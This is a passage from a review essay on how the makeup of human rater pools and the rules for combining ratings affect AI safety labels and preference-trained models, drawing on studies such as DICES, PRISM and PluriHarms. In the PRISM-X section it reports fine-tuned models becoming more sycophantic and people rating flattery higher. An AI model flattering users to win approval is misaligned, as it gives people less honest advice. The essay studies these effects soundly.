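| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | about 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | about 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 4.4% | 18.4% |

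Across all eight datasets, demographics explained an average of 5.25% of the variation in strictness, and cultural zones explained 5.08%. Each had a statistically significant effect in six of the eight. The high figure for CulturalFrames is hard to interpret because raters from different cultures judged different images. About 95% of the variation in strictness was between people within the same group.

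*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also reports a weak demographic signal in DICES, along with low agreement among raters. Their agreement score was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports the same score for DIVE, in which people from 30 demographic groups gave 31,980 responses to 1,000 prompt-image pairs.

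In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict people's ratings from different kinds of information about them. In DICES, examples of a rater's earlier ratings clearly improved the predictions, while demographics added little. The researchers also used an AI model to summarise each person's apparent values from those ratings, then grouped raters with similar values. Two groups preserved 60% of the useful information, and eight did about as well as a separate description of every rater.

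This suggests that the DICES raters fall into a few types, as Hong and Page's solvers do, but that these types don't closely match demographic categories. A developer who wants functional diversity might learn more from a short rating trial than from a form about age and ethnicity. But the types might differ mainly in how strictly they rate, in which case mixing them would add little new knowledge.

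Political views are sometimes more informative. Sorensen and colleagues found that political affiliation was highly predictive of answers to an American opinion survey. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found generally small associations between people's demographics and how they labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest was between political ideology and calling a post speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

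Estimates from the same dataset can depend on how researchers handle multiple ratings from one person. In POPQUORN, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of about 50 online comments. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* reports a notable signal from age and occupation in these ratings. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for each person's general strictness and found no rater characteristic that had a clear effect on its own. If one older rater is very strict, an analysis that ignores who gave each rating can treat that person's 50 or so ratings as if they came from 50 older people. Maurer and colleagues also used a method that shrinks small effects towards zero, so they may have missed some weak effects.

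### Differences on particular items

A group's general strictness doesn't show whether it is stricter than others about some items and more lenient about the rest. Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in POPQUORN and found that hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. In another dataset, on hate speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Age alone had no clear effect there because the two patterns ran in opposite directions.

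Saakyan and colleagues also divided countries into four groups using the map's two scales and counted the items that probably only one group would call unsafe. These made up 13.1% of DICES-990, 10.9% of D3CODE and roughly 10% of most of the datasets they could test. A stricter threshold reduced the overall figure to about 3%.

Small samples can produce such items by chance. Suppose 40% of people in each of two cultural groups would call an item unsafe, and five people from each group rate it. The method would flag the item about 27% of the time even though the groups have the same views.

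This is a smaller problem in DICES-990, where the analysis used an average of 52 raters per conversation. 107 conversations were unsafe only to the group with more traditional and survival-oriented values, and 23 only to the other group. Chance alone would probably have produced a more even split, so at least part of the difference seems real.

Demographic variety among raters may therefore matter a great deal for a small share of outputs and very little for the rest. Maurer and colleagues suggest asking many women of different backgrounds to rate texts that contain slurs against women, while other texts may need no special group. This would cost less than putting a fully varied panel on every item, but someone has to identify the sensitive items first. Saakyan and colleagues found that fine-tuned AI models could help with this, though models were unreliable substitutes for the raters.

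Matching a pool's demographics doesn't guarantee the same ratings. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the raters in D3CODE into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. One of these was the effect of how much importance people gave to protecting others from harm, a moral attitude that quotas for age and gender would not control.

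### Why the groups differ

These studies describe who disagrees with whom but can't establish why. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the lynching conversation because of generations of racial violence. That is plausible, but the ratings don't include the raters' reasons. The American and Indian raters in DICES-990 may differ in pay, first language and understanding of the questions, as well as in values. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions.

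An apparent group difference can also come from how researchers assign the work. In the hate-speech dataset, Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to texts with many slang words, misspellings or non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues attributed this to chance, concluding that more Hindu raters had happened to receive such texts and that they tended to rate them as not hateful.

Researchers can randomly assign raters texts, instructions and access to a chatbot, though not an ethnicity or upbringing. Such an experiment could show, for example, whether a shared chat room makes raters' mistakes more alike. In the data they analysed, Maurer and colleagues could not separate the effects of the work environment, the order of the texts or the format of the answers.

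Even a perfect analysis of the ratings would cover only the people who gave them. Before signing up for DICES, people learned that they would be rating adversarial conversations. Those who expected to find the conversations upsetting could decline, and they might have been the strictest raters.

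## Experiments on preference data: changing who rates and how ratings are combined

Researchers can learn from existing ratings who disagrees with whom, but not what a developer would gain by recruiting different raters. To learn that, they have to change the pool of raters, or the rule that combines their ratings, and measure the effect on the labels or on a model trained on them.

A direct test of Hong and Page's prediction would use comparisons whose right answers are known. Researchers would rank a large pool of raters by accuracy on half of the comparisons, then form two groups of equal size, one of the most accurate raters and one drawn at random. They would compare the groups' labels on the other half, and ideally train a reward model on each set. No published study appears to have done this with preference data. Researchers could run a version of the test on an existing dataset, DICES-350,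 in which a company's safety experts labelled the same conversations as the raters. They could rank raters by agreement with the experts on half of the conversations and test groups of five or ten on the other half, though accuracy would then mean only agreement with the experts.

*PrefMoE* (2026) spread a fixed number of comparisons over 10 to 100 annotators and scored each reward model by performance on simulated control tasks from the D4RL benchmark. Two ordinary reward models did worse as the number of annotators grew, which the paper attributes to conflicting criteria. Performance hardly changed for a model with several specialised parts, which could learn different annotators' preferences separately. Performance on a control task is a good measure because it doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions. But the experiment didn't select annotators for ability, so it can't show whether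 a random group does better than a group of the most able.

### What held-out raters can't reveal

Most studies of preference data have no such outside measure. Researchers hold out some raters, or some of each rater's scores, train a model on the rest, and check how well it predicts the held-out ratings. This shows whether a pattern in the pool's judgements is stable, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole pool shares, because the held-out ratings contain the same mistake.

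Suppose a pool of raters judges 1,000 comparisons. On 950 of them, 80% of raters pick the better reply. On the other 50, a hidden flaw, such as an unmentioned drug interaction, leads 90% to pick the worse one. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice will agree with a held-out rater 80.5% of the time. One that always picks the better reply will agree only 76.5% of the time, so it scores four points lower than a model that is wrong on all 50 flawed comparisons.

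Most of the annotation managers in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) tried to get their annotators to agree, but several acknowledged that high agreement does not mean the labels are correct.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of shared error. People and AI models labelled conversations using written definitions of harm, and the human majority disagreed with the AI majority about the user's intent in 91 cases. In these cases, the human annotators tended to file a conversation under one category when several could apply, and to flag alarming language, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. The method measures labels against the written definition, so it can detect when people misapply a definition but not when the definition itself is bad.

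### Letting different samples choose a model

PRISM, the source of the opening example about South Africa's president, allowed researchers to vary the pool of raters without collecting new ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants scored replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers encouraged them to discuss values and controversies and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good reply. The participants included an American and a British sample of about 300 people each, roughly matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

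Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from each of these samples and let each group pick the model it rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model would suit the whole sample, or a part of it, if everyone had to use it. In the American sample, groups of 10 picked unpopular models more often than groups of 100. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

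A hundred white participants, however, made better choices for the whole sample than a hundred drawn from everyone, though they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white pool. Sampling may explain part of its advantage, because a hundred people are a larger share of the white participants than of the full sample. If no draw includes anyone twice, the all-white groups overlap more, so their choices vary less.

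The study evaluated models using the same participants' ratings. That suits a study of what a population wants, but it can't show whether the chosen model gives correct answers. Choosing any single model also leaves many preferences unmet. When American participants saw replies from different models side by side, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time.

### Ratings that may not be preferences

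Using ratings to measure what people want assumes that they had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People with no opinion on a question may answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

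Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What happened | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the task, or the task was faulty | Fix the task or screen raters |
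| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps a weak one | Train on it, and preserve differences between raters |

To measure inconsistency, they paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They used PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which raters in the United States scored how harmful English prompts were. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

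In 44 of the PRISM cases, someone rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. PRISM participants also saw up to four replies at once, and a plain greeting may look better beside a refusal than beside a warmer greeting.

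More alarmingly, the paper reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. An appendix gives a similar figure, 55%, for 43,933 pairs. Participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 in all. That total is close to the appendix's, so the appendix probably counts pairs of different replies to the same prompt. If so, unequal scores often mean only that the rater liked one reply more than the other, which the slider was meant to record.

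The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In three of them, both prompts make the same request in different words. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across these three pairs, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The prompts in the other four pairs differ in severity, so raters had good reason to score them differently, but the 36% figure includes some of those differences as inconsistency.

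### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority label, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. But the details in the paper show that 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are the same size and rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

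An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly took the majority label from five raters. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The appendix doesn't give the number of prompts tested, so readers can't use these counts to confirm the 18.6%. The simulation also didn't test dropping half the raters at random, which would be a useful comparison because any change of pool can flip a prompt on which raters are almost evenly divided.

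Less consistent raters were also more lenient (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65), so filtering them out would make the labels stricter. Whether filtering removes noise or a real minority view depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation expected from grouping that rater's scores at random. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

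A filter based on this ratio could remove raters who distinguish between mild and serious cases. One rater might give a harm score of 10 to a request for help finding an old classmate's public profile and 90 to a request for help installing spyware on a partner's phone. If that rater's scores vary just as much in other themes, the ratio is about 1, even if they would give identical scores a month later. Another rater who gives every privacy request 90 gets a ratio near 0 and counts as highly consistent. People who condemn whole topics will also tend to give higher harm scores, which could partly explain the correlation.

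The filter probably wouldn't remove a particular demographic group, because age, gender, ethnicity, politics and the other traits tested explained almost none of the inconsistency. But it could still remove people who share a minority view and come from different backgrounds. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

Showing raters some items twice is a better way to tell leniency from carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

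Disagreement that recurs with new raters is less likely to come from individual carelessness. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers disagreed more about texts that had divided other human coders than about texts those coders had agreed on. The divisive texts may have been harder to judge, so this doesn't show that both sides were right.

*PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, suggests that people can have stable general preferences about AI and still judge specific models inconsistently. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back after two years. When participants reread what they had written about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. They then talked to four models, scored them and ranked them. The model they scored highest was also the one they ranked highest only 69% of the time,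 compared with 25% by chance.

Repeated ratings, like held-out raters, can miss errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Someone who doesn't know about a dangerous drug interaction may choose the dangerous reply every time and get a perfect score for consistency.

### When the outputs are too alike

Unlike Hong and Page's solvers, raters usually can't propose new solutions, so diversity among them can't help much if the outputs they compare are nearly the same.

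Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with what language models normally write in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies each, three of them selected to express different values on dimensions such as traditional against secular and survival against self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models wrote their own replies in English, they nearly always favoured secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

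Researchers usually collect outputs for comparison by sampling several replies independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four replies from the same model included at least one that expressed traditional values. If each reply has a 4% chance of being traditional, about 15% of sets of four include one, but only about 77 of every 1,000 pairs contrast a traditional reply with another kind. Only those pairs would show whether a rater prefers traditional replies, however many countries the raters come from.

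The remedy was to ask one model to write a set of four replies together, representing diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn a preference for any one of the four values. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of replies: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the deliberately varied replies from one model. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the reply closest to the target value. With either set of independent replies, fine-tuned models beat the original model at expressing that value about half the time, no better than chance. With the varied replies, they won roughly 70–90% of the time.

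GPT-4o also judged the results, so we can't tell whether people would like the trained models better. But the experiment isolates the problem well, since the models learned very little from replies that were too similar, even when the rater had a single fixed aim. The same limit would apply to a diverse pool of human raters.

The researchers used deliberately varied replies to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Of its prompts, 2,582 have at least ten raters each, so researchers can try different pools of raters on the same outputs. The choice of outputs affects what raters can express and, as the Borda-count examples showed, can also change which reply wins on average.

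### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed both the group of raters and the rule for combining ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. They then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, or White and Black participants, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' replies.

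Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The effects are small but consistent across seven models.

GPT-4o-mini may understand "emotional awareness" more as White raters do, so its scores don't show that those raters are better judges of it. Ali and colleagues report that its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but that agreement doesn't show whose understanding of the term the experts shared. The comparisons also didn't include an equally large mixed group, so they can't show whether mixing raters beats using the best single group.

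The rule for handling disagreement made a bigger difference. The table shows how much training reduced the toxicity score under each rule.

| Rule | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking the majority vote changed the score by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Majority voting did barely better than using one rater. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples, which could have explained its lead, but averaging did nearly as well without the extra examples. Averaging can reflect a dissenting rating that majority voting discards. For example, if two raters say a reply is not at all toxic and a third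 says it is extremely toxic, the majority label is 1 out of 5 and the rounded average is 2.

The last row of the table is weak evidence about the value of consensus. Raters disagreed on about 85% of items, so requiring full agreement left only about 260 of the 1,761. Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, but a lower toxicity score isn't always an improvement, since a model that refused every request would also score well.

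*PRISM-X* used people as judges instead. The returning participants compared four models without knowing which was which:

- the original model, a small Llama model that Meta had already trained on preferences
- the same model trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version that also learned each participant's individual preferences
- a Llama model that received a description of the participant in its instructions

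When people were shown one reply from each model, they chose the individualised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22% and the model with a description 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the original and the individualised model 5.8 points higher than the original, so most of the gain came from the pooled ratings. This doesn't show that the raters' diversity helped, because the study didn't include a model trained on the same number of ratings from a narrower pool.

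The two fine-tuned models also wrote longer replies, and a reply's odds of being chosen rose 57% with an extra 100 characters. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage. An AI grader found the fine-tuned models more sycophantic, and people gave sycophantic replies higher ratings. The same people supplied the training data and judged the models, so if they share a weakness for flattery, it will raise a model's score while making its advice less honest.

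### Adjusting for each rater

Two people can agree on which replies are best but use a 100-point scale differently, one giving scores from 60 to 80 and the other from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with a slope and an offset for each rater:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset.

The reward comes from one model trained on everyone's ratings. The offset is the rater's usual level, and the slope is how strongly the rater's scores respond to a change in reward. A separate fit for each person is unreliable when that person gave few ratings, so Raj pulls each slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own slope is

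τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much true slopes vary between people and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate.

In an invented example, the average slope is 10, the slope estimated from one rater's own data is 20, and τ² = 16. If the rater gave few ratings and V is 48, the weight is 0.25 and the method uses a slope of 12.5. If more ratings reduce V to 4, the weight is 0.8 and the slope becomes 18. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

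Raj tested the method by predicting scores that 1,394 PRISM participants had given but that the fit had not used.

| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.1 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate fit for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate fits with partial pooling | 23.3 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single fit for everyone, and by 9.7% on PluriHarms. Part of the gain remained even when Raj scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information, which suggests that much of it came from learning each person's usual level, or offset. Raters' backgrounds would not have replaced this adjustment, since only gender, of six characteristics tested, had a reliable effect, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Partial pooling also made predictions worse for two of three Llama models trained to score coherence.

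The adjustment changes the size of the differences between rewards, but not which reply the reward model ranks higher for a given rater, as long as the slope is positive. Accuracy on pairs of replies was 68.3% with or without it. The size of the differences can still affect reinforcement learning. In one training run, the unadjusted reward broke down once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but the adjusted reward did not.

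Raters with opposite tastes are a harder case. A rater who ranks replies in exactly the reverse of the pooled order would need a straight-line adjustment with a negative slope. Only one PRISM rater had a negative slope after partial pooling, but partial pooling pulls slopes towards a positive average, so this is weak evidence that opposite tastes are rare. The results are also judged against each rater's own held-out scores, so they can't reveal errors that all the raters share.

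A developer can teach raters a common rule instead of adjusting for differences between them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried two such rules for comparing stretches of behaviour. Under one, raters prefer the stretch that earns more reward. Under the other, called regret, they prefer the stretch that falls less far short of the best available decisions. Trained raters followed each rule more closely than untrained raters did. Teaching the regret rule produced near-optimal behaviour more often than teaching no rule, but teaching the reward rule gave comparatively poor results. The researchers could detect this failure because they knew the target reward function, whereas a test of agreement among the trained raters would have missed it.

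### Raters who see one another's reasons

Most of these experiments combine judgements that people made separately. Letting raters read and answer one another's reasons makes rating more like the search in Hong and Page's model.

In *Cicero* (2018), workers identified the relationships stated in a text, a task with known answers. They argued in several rounds and could reply to each other's specific points. Their individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when workers saw only a single prewritten justification for the opposing answer. The workers who argued could also cite rules from their training materials, which probably helped them settle disputes, but raters who disagree about whether a reply is too blunt may have no such rules.

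*Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) found that a majority vote of independent annotators was more accurate for marking objects in overhead images than a process in which later annotators checked and corrected the first one's work. Unlike the solvers in Hong and Page's relay, reviewers of real labels can introduce new errors. Even groups of annotators missed objects hidden by shade or low contrast.

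*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also tested discussion among AI raters. Groups of three AI reviewers discussed 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Their private ratings were closer to the human experts' verdicts after the discussion than before.

People may behave differently. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In the closest comparisons, the rate of full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points higher in the agent groups than in the human groups. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. Agreement among the agents was also a poor indicator of whether they were right.

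Bad reasons can also persuade raters. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reasons written by AI models swayed people's judgements of how plausible an answer was. A trial of shared reasons therefore needs to measure both whether raters change their minds and whether they move towards the right answer.

No published trial appears to have measured how letting human raters exchange reasons affects a preference dataset or a model trained on it. Community Alignment would be a good dataset to start with, because its raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. Researchers could ask new raters to choose privately, show them explanations from both sides, and ask them to choose again. On prompts with a known right answer, they could count how many switches were to that answer. On other prompts, they could measure only whether agreement rose, which would happen whether raters had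 learned something or simply deferred.
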